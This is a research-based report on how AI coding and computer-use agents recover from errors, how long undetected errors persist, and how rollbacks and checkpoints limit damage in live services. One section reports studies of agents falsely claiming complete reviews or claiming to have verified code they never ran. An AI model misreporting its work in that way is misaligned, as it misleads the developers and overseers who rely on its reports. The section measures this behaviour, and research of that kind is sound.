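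The columns measure different things. Arimbur counted programs that eventually passed every test, while Zhang and Kothari counted an error as fixed if the next attempt passed more test cases. Both found that wrong output is hard to repair. An error message about an undefined name identifies the name, which is usually enough to find the fix. A wrong output shows only that the logic is faulty somewhere, and a program that is too slow may need a different algorithm. The figure for crashes in Java comes from only 17 errors, so it may be due to chance.

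Errors that are easy to fix are also rare on hard problems. About 95% of the failures Zhang and Kothari recorded were wrong outputs or programs that exceeded the time limit. So an agent's overall recovery rate will depend mostly on the errors it is worst at fixing.

How the model uses the feedback matters too. Arimbur found that Llama 3.3 70B gained 6.7 percentage points from two rounds of repair when the prompt only asked for a corrected program, and 12.2 points when the prompt asked it to work out what the error meant and what caused it. Some of that difference may be variation between runs, because the model's first-attempt scores also differed by three points. In Zhang and Kothari's experiment, the two reasoning models kept improving over ten attempts, while the other models often stopped improving after one or two attempts.

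Coding agents that work on whole software projects can recover from a few errors. *Unveiling Pitfalls* (Chen, Ma and Jiang, 2025) studied eight agents from late 2024 and early 2025 on 500 real problems that users had reported in open-source software. The agents solved 53.8% of the problems when their code produced no errors along the way, and 58.6% when it produced one or two. The rate fell to 37.2% with 11 to 15 errors and 22.6% with more than 20. Harder problems probably cause both more errors and more failures, so the figures don't prove that the errors caused the failures. Still, an agent whose code has produced many errors is unlikely to succeed.

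### Recovery on desktops and websites

Agents that operate websites and office software rarely get a test result. They see a screenshot or a reply from a tool, which shows what happened but not whether it was right. In an example from *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026), a user asked for a spending limit worth 20,000 yuan. The agent correctly converted the sum to $2,857.14 but then set the limit at 20,000, and the tool accepted it. The agent compared the two figures, recognised that it had used the wrong currency, and set the limit again.

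Duan and colleagues measured how often AI agents fix their own mistakes in ordinary use. Their dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 agent runs on desktop and web tasks. The agents made 1,403 errors and recovered from 725 of them (52%) without outside help. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers then checked every mark.

| | Desktop tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
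| Errors | 1,202 | 201 |
| Recovered without help | 659 (54.8%) | 66 (32.8%) |
| Median steps from error to recovery | 2 | 3 |
| Longest recovery, in steps | 78 | 48 |

The web agent used a different model (GPT-5) and different software, and the desktop tasks include some work in browsers. This comparison therefore doesn't show that recovering from mistakes is harder on websites. The records of the web agent's runs also lacked screenshots, which would have made some recoveries harder to confirm.

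Most of the models date from 2025, so current agents may well do better. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 from 60.9%. The gap between the two Claude models was about as large on tasks where all three models had made errors, so easier tasks don't explain it. Typical recovery speed hardly differed, with a median of two steps for each model.

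When agents recognised an error, they usually did so about one step after making it, and most of the variation in recovery time came after that. Of the desktop errors that an agent visibly recognised and later recovered from, 73.3% were fixed within two steps of being recognised, while the rest sometimes took far longer. For example, an agent may see at once that it has opened the wrong file and still need many steps to restore what it changed there.

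The medians cover only errors the agent recovered from. Nearly half of the desktop errors and two thirds of the web errors were still there when the run ended. A few of those probably came too late in the run for the agent to fix.

Agents that recovered from individual errors did not always complete the task. They completed 60.0% of the runs in which they recovered from every error, 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none, and 18.0% of those in which they recovered from some. The partly recovered runs may have involved harder tasks, which would lower their completion rate. Each must have had at least two errors, whereas a run with no recovery may have had just one. The figures do show that one remaining error is often enough to make a task fail, and that an agent can have a respectable average recovery rate and still fail most of its tasks.

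An agent can recover from its errors and still fail the task, as happened in 40% of fully recovered runs. The agent may have run out of steps or misjudged something that nobody marked as an error.

Duan and colleagues also asked whether recovering from one error helps with the next. After an agent recovered from an error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. They suggest that the agent reuses what it has just learned. It is at least as likely that some types of error are easy for that agent, so it recovers from them every time. A fair test would have to compare the same later error with and without the earlier recovery.

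Li and Cai report a much lower recovery rate. They ran a small model, Qwen3-8B, on two sets of tasks that require a series of tool calls, some of them in conversation with a simulated customer. Before any training in recovery, the model made at least one error in 83.68% of the runs. It recovered from 18.74% of its erroneous steps, and it corrected every error in 14.19% of the runs that contained errors. On the customer-service tasks, it corrected every error in only 3.37% of such runs.

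The result differs from ReInBench's partly because the two studies count errors differently. Duan and colleagues treat repeated failures to fix one problem as a single error, while Li and Cai count every erroneous step. Suppose an agent mistypes a name and corrects it, then chooses the wrong account in nine consecutive steps and never corrects that. Under ReInBench's method the recovery rate is 50%, because the agent recovered from one of two errors. Counting steps gives 10%. The studies also used different tasks, and Li and Cai had another AI model judge each step, with no human check. Qwen3-8B is also far smaller than the models in ReInBench. So neither figure can serve as a general recovery rate for agents, and anyone who needs q for the cost formula should measure it on the task in question.

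### When to stop retrying

Suppose an agent has just failed a test. One more attempt costs c and succeeds with probability r, and if the agent stops, handing the problem over to a person or a stronger model costs F. Stopping now costs F. Trying once more and then stopping costs c + (1 − r)F on average. Another attempt is therefore worth making when

rF > c, or F > c / r

Looking one attempt ahead is enough as long as the chance of success keeps falling, as it did in Arimbur's results on the 164 Python problems. Adding up the counts for all seven models gives the following.

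| Repair attempt | Programs still failing | Fixed by this attempt | Worth making if handing over costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 229 | 78 (34%) | 2.9 attempts |
| Second | 151 | 21 (14%) | 7.2 attempts |
| Third | 130 | 16 (12%) | 8.1 attempts |
| Fourth | 114 | 4 (4%) | 28.5 attempts |

If a person needs five minutes to take over, handing over costs about $2.80 at the average US wage used earlier, as much as 14 attempts at 20 cents each. The agent should then make up to three repairs.

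The right limit on repair attempts varies between models and problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed 15 of its 22 failures at the first repair attempt and only one more in the next three, so a second attempt was rarely worth it. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 needed four attempts to solve about half of the 32 difficult LeetCode problems and had solved 22 by the tenth. With a limit of two or three repairs, it would have missed many of those solutions. The best source for r is a log of the agent's own retries on similar work.

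Whether an agent's score improves between attempts can be a better guide to when it should stop than any fixed limit. Zhang and Kothari describe one problem on which OpenAI's o4-mini passed 98.3% of the test cases, then 99.1%, then all of them. On another, DeepSeek-R1 passed 99.56% on its first attempt and still passed 99.56% on its tenth, because its program was too slow and no revision changed the underlying method.

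A sensible rule, then, is to allow the first repair almost always, and to allow more only while the results improve and c / r stays below the cost of handing over. If the agent submits a program it has already tried, it should stop at once. Software can detect the repetition by comparing the files, which takes very little computation. Stopping at that point would have cut short more than a third of the hopeless runs in *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*. The next step should usually be a fresh attempt without the failed history. If several fresh attempts also fail, the problem is probably beyond the model, and a person or a stronger model should take over.

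This rule applies only when the agent can check whether it has succeeded. Without such a check, another round can ruin more correct answers than it fixes wrong ones, as Claude Haiku 4.5's review did on the reasoning puzzles. An agent without tests should reread its work once if the answer is easy to verify. Otherwise, it should leave the answer alone or find some outside evidence.

For desktop and web agents, the equivalent question is how long to wait before stepping in. At least half of the desktop recoveries in ReInBench took no more than two steps. After two steps, at most 27% of all errors were still unfixed but would be fixed later, while 45% would never be fixed. The agent therefore had at most a 38% chance of fixing an error on its own once it had lasted longer than two steps. For web tasks, the same calculation gives at most 20% after three steps.

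Whether to wait even that long depends on what the agent might do in the meantime. Duan and colleagues built a tool called ReCoF to predict which errors an agent will fix, but even a good prediction isn't enough to decide whether to wait. Letting an agent click around a flight-booking page for three more steps does little harm, but if one of those steps could buy the ticket, whoever is watching should stop the agent immediately, even if it would probably have noticed the mistake.

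## How errors are noticed, and how long the missed ones last

Duan and colleagues found that agents working on desktop tasks usually recognise their own errors about one step after making them, if they recognise them at all. An error the agent misses remains until another check catches it. For code, these checks include a compiler, tests, static analysis, human review, production monitoring and user complaints. The time before an error is caught increases roughly in that order, from seconds to months or years.

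### What each check catches

| Check | Catches | Cannot see | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Invalid syntax, mismatched types and, in most compiled languages, undefined names | Wrong logic in valid code | Seconds |
| Tests | Wrong results on the inputs somebody chose | Other inputs, and requirements that the test's author also misread | Seconds to an hour |
| Static analysis (software that examines code without running it) | Known bad patterns, such as undefined variables or unsafe database queries | Whether the code does what its users need | Seconds to minutes, once somebody runs it |
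| Human review | Misread requirements, poor design, broken conventions | Many faults that appear only under heavy load or with unusual data | Minutes to days |
| Production monitoring | Crashes, slow responses, rising error rates | Wrong results that look normal | Minutes to hours after the faulty code first runs |
| User complaint | Anything that bothers a user enough to report it | Harm that no user notices or connects with the software | Hours to years |

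These delays are rules of thumb. The rounding error on the invoices would get past almost every check, because the code compiles, no test covers rounding, and a wrong rounding rule matches no known bad pattern. A reviewer who knows the tax rules might spot it. Otherwise it would probably last until a customer or an accountant adds up the figures, since monitoring would show a healthy system sending its invoices on time.

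A check shortens the delay only if somebody runs it and acts on the result. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a change that the coding agent Devin made to Firecrawl, a popular web-scraping tool. The new code used a variable that the function never defined. Python doesn't check names before a program runs, so the fault caused no crash until somebody used that function. Static analysis finds this kind of fault in seconds, but the fix took 42 days. In Intel's librealsense, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant without defining it, and the fix took more than three weeks.

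Human review often doesn't happen. On GitHub, developers propose changes as pull requests, which a project's maintainers can merge into the main code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review.

Production monitoring can also miss faulty code. The most common issue Liu and colleagues found, with 41,374 cases, was code that catches every kind of error in the same way. In the web-archiving tool ArchiveBox, for example, Claude Code wrote a few lines that load a data file and, if loading fails for any reason, continue without reporting an error. A monitor that counts crashes would not detect the failure. A maintainer fixed this code within hours.

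The few errors that escape early checks can account for nearly all the time that errors go uncorrected. Suppose, using invented figures, that a compiler catches 60% of an agent's errors within a minute, tests catch 25% after ten minutes, a reviewer catches 10% after a day, and the remaining 5% reach customers and last 90 days. The median delay is a minute, but the average is 4.6 days, and the errors that reach customers account for 98% of it. Running the tests twice as fast would barely change the average. If the reviewer caught one in five of the errors that now reach customers, the average would fall by almost a day.

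### Why a passing test is weak evidence

*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes two ways that tests miss errors. One is a coverage gap, where no test runs the changed code. The other is a semantic blind spot, where a test runs the code but accepts behaviour that is only superficially correct. For example, a test that calculates an invoice in whole euros, with tax that needs no rounding, has a blind spot because the right and wrong rounding rules give the same total.

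SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A patch (a set of edits meant to fix a problem) counts as a solution if it passes the project's tests, but some incorrect patches pass too. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two early estimates of how often this happens. One study of three systems found that 7.8% of passing patches were incorrect. Another examined 251 patches by a single agent on the original version of the benchmark and found that 12.75% of them were incorrect but had passed.

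*SWE-ABS* added tests aimed at both weaknesses, and they rejected about 20% of the patches that had previously passed (2,184 of 11,041), according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). Some of those patches may still be correct, because a strict test can reject a valid solution that differs from the one its author had in mind. Before reporting its results, *SWE-ABS* found this problem in its new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks and revised or removed those tests. The original tests can also be too strict, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, because developers wrote them to check one specific change, not to judge every possible solution.

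Project maintainers apply a higher standard than tests do. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the benchmark's tests.

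That estimate allows for inconsistent reviewing. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the same projects had accepted years earlier, and they approved only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. After this correction, the models' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the tests.

The maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to solve the problem or broke other code, and others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. They therefore found functional faults in fewer than half of the passing patches. The agents also had only one attempt, with no chance to respond to a reviewer, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Current agents may do better, but the gap between passing and mergeable is still large enough that a team should not treat a test score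 as its agent's first-pass reliability.

How much a pass should reassure anyone also depends on how likely the agent was to be right. Suppose a set of tests accepts every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. If half of an agent's programs are correct, a program that passes is correct 95% of the time:

0.50 / (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.05) = 0.95

If 5% of an agent's programs are correct, a program that passes the tests is correct 51% of the time. The chance of success usually falls with each repair attempt, so a program that first passes on the fifth attempt deserves closer review than one that passes on the first. Retrying until the tests pass also gives wrong programs more chances to pass.

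### When agents report success wrongly

People often learn how a task went from the agent's final message. In an example from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked an agent to re-check a finished feature item by item. The agent replied that all ten items were in place and that the feature worked. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error, because the database lacked a column the feature needed.

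In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often such reports are false. They planted defects in sets of files, including code, mathematical proofs and a software team's backlog, and asked agents running on twelve models to review the files. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. The files were small enough for each model to read them all.

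The agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the skipped files. Claude Fable 5 had the best coverage of the twelve models but covered every file in only 47 of its 100 runs. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that covered every file.

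These results are also a reason not to rely on one agent to review another's code without further checks. A reviewing agent that skips files but reports full coverage may be worse than no reviewer, because a person who believes the report has less reason to check the code. In the cost formula, a false report can increase how long an error goes uncorrected and lower the recovery rate.

An agent's own tests can also miss its errors. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine recent models chains of 5 to 15 programming requests, each of which built on the agent's own earlier code. Failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations. If an agent misreads a requirement, it can write a test with the same misreading, and the test will pass.

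Admissions of failure are more trustworthy than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, compared the builders' final reports with records of what they had done. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

In four of the nine false reports, the agent said that its code worked or that it had verified the code, although it had never run the final version. Software could catch some of these cases by checking whether the last test run came after the last edit. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that even an agent that completes its task can misdescribe what it saw or why its fix works.

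### What stays in the code

Liu and colleagues collected 302,600 commits (saved sets of changes) made by five AI coding assistants in 6,299 open-source repositories. They ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit to find new issues, then checked whether each issue was still in the latest version of the project. The share of commits that introduced at least one issue ranged from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Google's Gemini. Of the 464,900 issues they tracked, 22.7% remained in the latest version.

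Most of the surviving issues are not bugs. Code smells, such as unused variables, made up 89.3% of the issues introduced. They make code harder to maintain but rarely cause a failure by themselves. Another 6.0% of issues affected correctness and 4.7% affected security. Even if every correctness and security issue had survived, smells would make up just over half of the survivors. A maintainer may have seen an unused variable and decided to leave it, so an issue that survives has often been tolerated rather than missed. Some smells do delay the detection of bugs, though, as ArchiveBox's silent error handling could have done.

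Old issues were about as likely to remain as new ones. Of the issues less than three months old, 21.3% were still present, compared with 22.8% of those more than nine months old. If projects found and removed issues at a steady rate, a much smaller share of the old ones would remain. Perhaps projects either remove an issue soon after it appears or hardly ever remove it. But this is only a guess, because the age groups come from different periods and probably from a different mix of projects and assistants.

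The figures also contain a fair amount of measurement error. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 85.9% of the issues were real, and that the software had correctly judged whether an issue survived in 84.8% of cases. An issue can also disappear because somebody deleted or rewrote the file for another reason, without noticing the fault.

The assistants' commits removed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed.

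### Comparisons with human code

Liu and colleagues tracked only AI-written commits, so their results can't show whether agents leave more errors behind than people do. Other researchers have made that comparison, and agents did better in some of their results.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of coding agents. Developers reverted (undid entirely) 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human ones. They reverted commits by the agent Aider even less often than Claude Code's, and commits by another agent, OpenHands, more often than human ones. A low revert rate is a good sign, but it covers only errors that somebody noticed and fixed by removing the whole change. Many developers write a new fix instead.

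For each bug fix by a human developer, Khosravani and Mockus also checked who had last changed the same file before the fix. Claude Code had made that change only a third as often as its share of commits would predict. This is evidence against the view that agents introduce more bugs, but it leaves out bugs that agents fixed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 69.6% of the fixes to agents' pull requests came from the same agent. If Claude Code's users also ask it to fix its own mistakes, the measure misses many of those mistakes.

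*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, July 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people, all in Python projects. It traced bug fixes back to the commits that seemed to have caused the bugs. Agents' pull requests contained such a commit slightly less often than human ones at all four stages of the projects' use of agents. The difference was statistically significant only at the last stage, and was very small even there. The tracing software is unreliable. In an earlier evaluation, only 39% of the commits it identified had really caused a bug, and it missed a third of the commits that had. The study could therefore have missed a real difference in either direction.

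Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found the opposite. They looked for later pull requests that fixed a fault in an earlier one. A language model, checked against human judgments, confirmed each match. Within 30 days, 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests needed such a fix. In the same repositories over the same period, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes within 30 days came in the first week. More fixes in a month could mean that agents make more mistakes, or that people notice agents' mistakes sooner.

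The studies may disagree partly because they cover different agents. OpenAI's Codex appears mostly in pull requests, and Claude Code mostly in direct commits. Khosravani and Mockus found that a survey based on pull requests misses 79% of the repositories where commits show that Claude Code was used. So agents' pull requests could need more fixes than people's even if Claude Code's commits need fewer reverts.

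*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) measured how long lines of code last before somebody changes them, following 648,959 lines in 215 repositories until the end of 2025. It separated Devin, which works largely on its own, from four agents that developers supervise more closely, mainly Copilot and Codex. The table compares its results with those of the studies that counted reverts and fixes.

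| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Commits reverted: Claude Code (Khosravani and Mockus) | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Commits reverted: Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| Commits reverted: OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |
| Pull requests fixed within 30 days, same period (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) | 3.68% | 2.34% |
| Lines changed within 14 days: supervised agents (Rahman and colleagues) | 8.3% | 9.6% |
| Lines changed within 14 days: Devin | 12.0% | 9.6% |
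| Lines changed by the end of 2025: all agents | 28.0% | 34.5% |

The survival figures give each pull request equal weight, regardless of its size. Rahman and colleagues illustrate the effect with 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody ever changes. Within a week, 91% of the code has changed if every line counts equally, but only 1% if every pull request does. When the researchers counted every line equally in their own data, the difference between agents and people was no longer statistically significant.

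In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, November 2026), the same researchers tested how much the result depends on such choices. They ran 88 versions of the analysis on the same pull requests, varying, among other things, how they followed a line through later edits, what they counted as a change, and whether they compared code within one repository or across all of them.

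For Devin, the result depended on the choices made in the analysis. When every line was treated as independent, 15 of 22 versions of the analysis across repositories showed that people changed Devin's code sooner than human code. But lines in the same repository tend to change together, and once the analysis allowed for that, only three versions showed this difference, no more than chance would produce. Within repositories, none of the 22 versions showed any difference. The results for supervised agents were more consistent. Their code lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 versions and was changed sooner in one, with no clear difference in the other 19.

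A search term can create a false result. In their first study, the researchers sorted later changes by keywords in the developers' messages. When they also matched keywords inside longer words, the security keyword "auth" matched "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to their commits. The share of changes to agents' code that seemed to concern testing or security rose from 3.9% to 29.7%. In the second study, they sorted the changes with language models and corrected for the models' errors. About one change in four fixed a defect, in both agents' code and human code.

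None of these survival results directly measures how long it takes to notice an error. A line can stay unchanged because it works or because nobody has found its error, and a correct line can change the next day because the project needs a new feature. Together, the comparisons don't establish whether agents' merged code is more or less reliable than people's, and they provide the least evidence about errors that nobody has noticed yet.

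### How long flaws last in human-written software

Security flaws in human-written software can last for years when they give users no reason to complain. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos et al., 2022) estimated the time between the change that introduced a flaw and the change that fixed it in large open-source projects. The average was about four years. It was about two years in Chromium, the browser project behind Google Chrome, and about seven in the encryption library OpenSSL. These averages include only flaws that somebody eventually found.

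The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, so a flaw's age did not affect its chance of being removed in a given month. With an average lifetime of four years, about 2% of flaws would be gone within 30 days, 10% within five months and 22% within a year. A study that follows code for 30 days, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did, would miss about 98% of flaws like these. Coding agents have been in wide use for less than two years, so it is too early to know how long hidden flaws in their code will last.

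An estimate of S for the cost formula should treat silent errors separately from those that cause a crash or a failed test. A team that bases its estimate on last month's incident log will usually underestimate S, because the log contains only errors somebody has noticed.

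## What rolling back software releases can and cannot rescue

Some errors get past every check and reach the users of a live service. They may still do little harm if few users have the faulty version and the operator can quickly return to the previous one. Large operators have designed their release methods around this idea, which works well for errors that show up within hours but much less well for errors that stay hidden for months.

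### How operators limit a bad release

In a canary release, a new version goes to a small share of users or machines first, and the operator compares them with the rest. A staged rollout continues in steps until everyone has the new version. The software blogger paddo (2026) describes several companies' schedules in *The Rollback Is the Product*. Vercel, which hosts websites, moves a release through 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users, with six hours at each stage. Amazon starts on one machine, moves to a small region and then larger ones, and takes most of a week to finish.

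If an error shows up while only 5% of users have the new version, the harm per hour (h in the cost formula) is about a twentieth of what it would be if everyone had it. But on Vercel's schedule, half the users have the new version after 18 hours, and everyone has it after a day.

A small first group also produces a weak signal. Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests in six hours, and a new version fails on one request in 10,000. A 5% canary handles 5,000 requests in that time, so there is only a 39% chance that it fails at all before the next stage.

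Feature flags are settings that turn a piece of code on or off while the program runs, so an operator can withdraw a feature without a new release. But developers have to build the flag in beforehand, because adding one during an outage takes another release.

With automatic rollback, software monitors each new release and reinstalls the previous version if, for example, the error rate rises. Stripe released its payment software 5,978 times in one year, and 1,100 of those releases (18%) failed their checks and triggered an automatic rollback. According to paddo, reliability stayed above 99.999% throughout. This is good evidence that fast repair can make up for frequent failure, although Stripe didn't say how many of the rollbacks were false alarms.

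All these methods need a signal that appears quickly, a known culprit and a safe earlier state.

| Method | When the error must show up | How the operator knows the culprit | What the operator returns to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary release | While only the small group has the new version | The small group differs from the rest in little else | The old version, which everyone else still has |
| Staged rollout | Before the last stage | Failures follow the stages | The old version, still running wherever the rollout has not arrived |
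| Feature flag | Before developers remove the flag | Somebody has to work out which flag to turn off | The old code, if it is still there and fits the current data |
| Automatic rollback | While the software is monitoring the release | The newest release is the default suspect | The previous version |

The evidence that a release needs rolling back can arrive far too slowly. In April 2026 Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about its coding agent, Claude Code, to three changes, including a cut in reasoning effort. Several weeks of internal testing had not revealed the problem. Giving the changes to 5% of users for six hours would hardly have helped, because the evidence came from complaints that built up slowly.

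An outage can also have a cause other than a software release. In November 2025, a change to database permissions at the internet company Cloudflare made a query return duplicate rows. The file built from those rows was too large for the company's proxy software, which crashed, and the outage lasted nearly six hours. Reinstalling an earlier version of the software would not have fixed the file, because the duplicate rows came from the database.

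Rolling back to an earlier version is safe only if that version still works with the current data. If a release deletes a column from a database, the old version may crash when it tries to read that column. The usual precaution is to add the replacement column first and keep the old one until a rollback is unlikely. Phone apps are even harder to roll back, because the developer cannot recall a version that users have already installed.

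The release software can fail too. Microsoft normally sends changes to Azure AD, its login service, through five groups of machines over several days, starting with a group that holds no customer data. In 2020, a latent defect in the release software sent one change to all five groups at once, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft posts root cause analysis*.

### A rollback that worked

On 23 July 2026, customers across North America lost access to services in Microsoft's West US cloud region. Microsoft's engineers ended the outage by rolling back a network change. w.media's *Microsoft Azure outage* (2026) gives the timeline from Microsoft's preliminary review.

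| Time (UTC) | Event | Minutes since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 14:44 | Disruption begins | |
| 17:45 | Engineers start the rollback | 181 |
| 18:26 | Rollback complete, network healthy | 41 |
| 19:41 | All services recovered | 75 |

Engineers began investigating at 14:45, so they noticed the failure within a minute. Finding the cause took three hours, more than 60% of the outage. Halving that time would have saved an hour and a half, while halving the rollback time would have saved about 20 minutes.

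The trouble began with the repair of an optical device. Before such work, Microsoft's software identifies the equipment involved and removes the routes that send traffic through it. A defect made the software select every optical device carrying traffic out of one data centre. A safety check was meant to confirm that one of two redundant paths would stay open, but it tested the devices one at a time. Removing any single device would have been safe, so the check did not block the removal of all of them.

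Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026) quotes Microsoft's later review on why the cause was hard to find. The physical links still looked healthy, and the symptoms suggested a routing problem between Microsoft and other companies' networks. Engineers had stopped all physical work in the region but did not connect the outage with the repair, because only its preparations had run and they had not succeeded. Surfing Complexity guesses that the repair was therefore missing from the log of recent changes.

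Microsoft also had an automatic rollback system, which detected the failed devices and tried several times to restore them. Every attempt failed because the system needed the connection that the change had cut. A rollback system has to keep working when the thing it is meant to repair has failed. An agent can have the same problem if it changes the firewall on a remote server and locks itself out, because it can no longer connect to undo the change.

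Finding the cause also took longer than the rollback when several of Azure's networking services failed on 30 September. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) shows that customers had trouble from 20:30 UTC and that engineers identified the responsible change at 23:55. They started the rollback in one region at 01:15 and checked the result before continuing, since a rollback can itself go wrong. They finished an hour later.

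Some of the affected gateways, which connect customers' own networks to Azure, recovered earlier, by 22:36, more than an hour before anyone had identified the cause. After failing for about half an hour to fetch their settings, they had loaded a stored copy of the last settings known to work. Returning to a known good state can therefore work without a diagnosis, provided that the fault is in the part being rolled back.

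A recent change can also start a failure that continues after the change is undone. On 29 September, an update to an internal service in Sweden emptied its caches, which held recently used data so that the service didn't have to request it from another system. Requests to that system rose to about 20 times their normal level and exhausted its network connections. Its servers then failed a health check that required a database connection, so they restarted, which left fewer servers to handle the requests. Reversing the update would not by itself have refilled the caches or stopped the restarts. Engineers ended the outage by removing the database connection from the health check, and did not trace the extra traffic to the update until half an hour later.

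### A hidden error that defeated rollback

On 12 November 2026, a Microsoft 365 outage cut off millions of people from their email and disrupted Teams, SharePoint and other services. It lasted from 16:20 UTC that day until 16:10 the next, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's final report. Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Microsoft ruled out AI and cyberattack as causes.

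A latent error in a Windows fix from July caused the global outage. Microsoft had written the fix for its network gateways, the servers through which users reach Exchange Online, its email service. According to the company's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), the fix went out in stages over several weeks without any sign of trouble. It then ran worldwide for more than three months.

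Under heavy load, the fix caused lock contention, in which many processes wait for the same locked resource. Contention is worse on machines with more processor cores, because more processes can compete for the lock at once. The fix had passed Microsoft's load tests, but those ran on older machines with fewer cores.

In its final report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) lists three conditions that coincided that day. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved onto the gateways that Exchange Online uses, and North American traffic was at its daily peak. In its preliminary report, Microsoft had attributed the missing capacity, nearly 14% of the servers, to an unrelated issue the day before. Microsoft says the gateways could normally have handled all three conditions together. The staged rollout in the summer could test the fix only under the conditions of those weeks,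 which probably did not include this combination.

When the first servers stopped responding, the traffic system sent their users to healthy ones, as it should. Each remaining server then had more work and was more likely to hit the same bug. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive. With only a fifth of the servers left, each would have had to carry five times its usual traffic. Barriers between regions should have contained the failure, but a separate fault had disabled them.

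Engineers received an alert at 16:20, as the outage began. They didn't work out until about 19:20 that failing servers, not more users, were causing the high load. Restarting servers didn't help, because the waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed them again.

Microsoft's usual tools for reversing a change were of little use during its Microsoft 365 outage. Charles Lamanna, the executive who explained the outage publicly, wrote that rollback, feature flags and flighting (giving a change to selected users first) were "unable to quickly revert the change" because the bug was several months old (Constantin, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, 2026).

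Older changes are harder to find and undo for several reasons, although Lamanna did not specify in the statement which of them applied here. A rollback normally returns to the version just before the current one, and after three months that version is likely to contain the same bug. Going back further would also remove every later improvement and security update. A flag works only if developers built one around that particular change and have not since removed it. Once a rollout has reached every machine, no machines running the old version are left to take over the traffic. Engineers looking for the cause also usually check that day's changes before considering one made in July.

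The engineers wrote a new update that returned only the affected part of Windows to its earlier behaviour. They began installing it at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the outage started, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). They then brought the servers back in batches, starting with Asia Pacific and then Europe, which took almost nine more hours. Microsoft still had a safe earlier state in that it knew how the code used to work, but it had no fast way to return to it.

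The outage also did some harm that restoring the service did not undo. Email to consumer accounts that had been inactive for more than 30 days expired in the queue, and the senders received non-delivery notices. Microsoft says all business email was eventually delivered. Its tool for removing malicious messages after delivery also ran late, so some of them may have stayed in inboxes longer than usual. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) quotes an account of these findings.

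Giret (2026) reports in *Microsoft Declared "Code Red" Alert After Historic Service Outage* that Microsoft now aims to deal with major outages within an hour. That will take more than faster diagnosis, because in the West US outage the rollback and recovery alone took nearly two hours.

### How long to keep a checkpoint

Old code usually survives somewhere, but old data may not. Suppose a company copies its database every W hours and deletes each copy after K hours. An error enters the data, and nobody notices for L hours. The last clean copy may date from as much as W hours before the error, so by the time somebody notices, it may be L + W hours old. If finding the cause and starting to restore the data takes another D hours, the copy must survive that long too:

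K > L + W + D

A company has to keep checkpoints for longer than an error can go unnoticed, with enough extra time to cover diagnosis and the gap between copies. If it makes copies daily, an error goes unnoticed for 30 days and diagnosis takes two more, it has to keep each copy for more than 33 days. A company that deletes its backups after 30 days could lose the last clean copy of its invoices just before it discovers a month-old rounding error.

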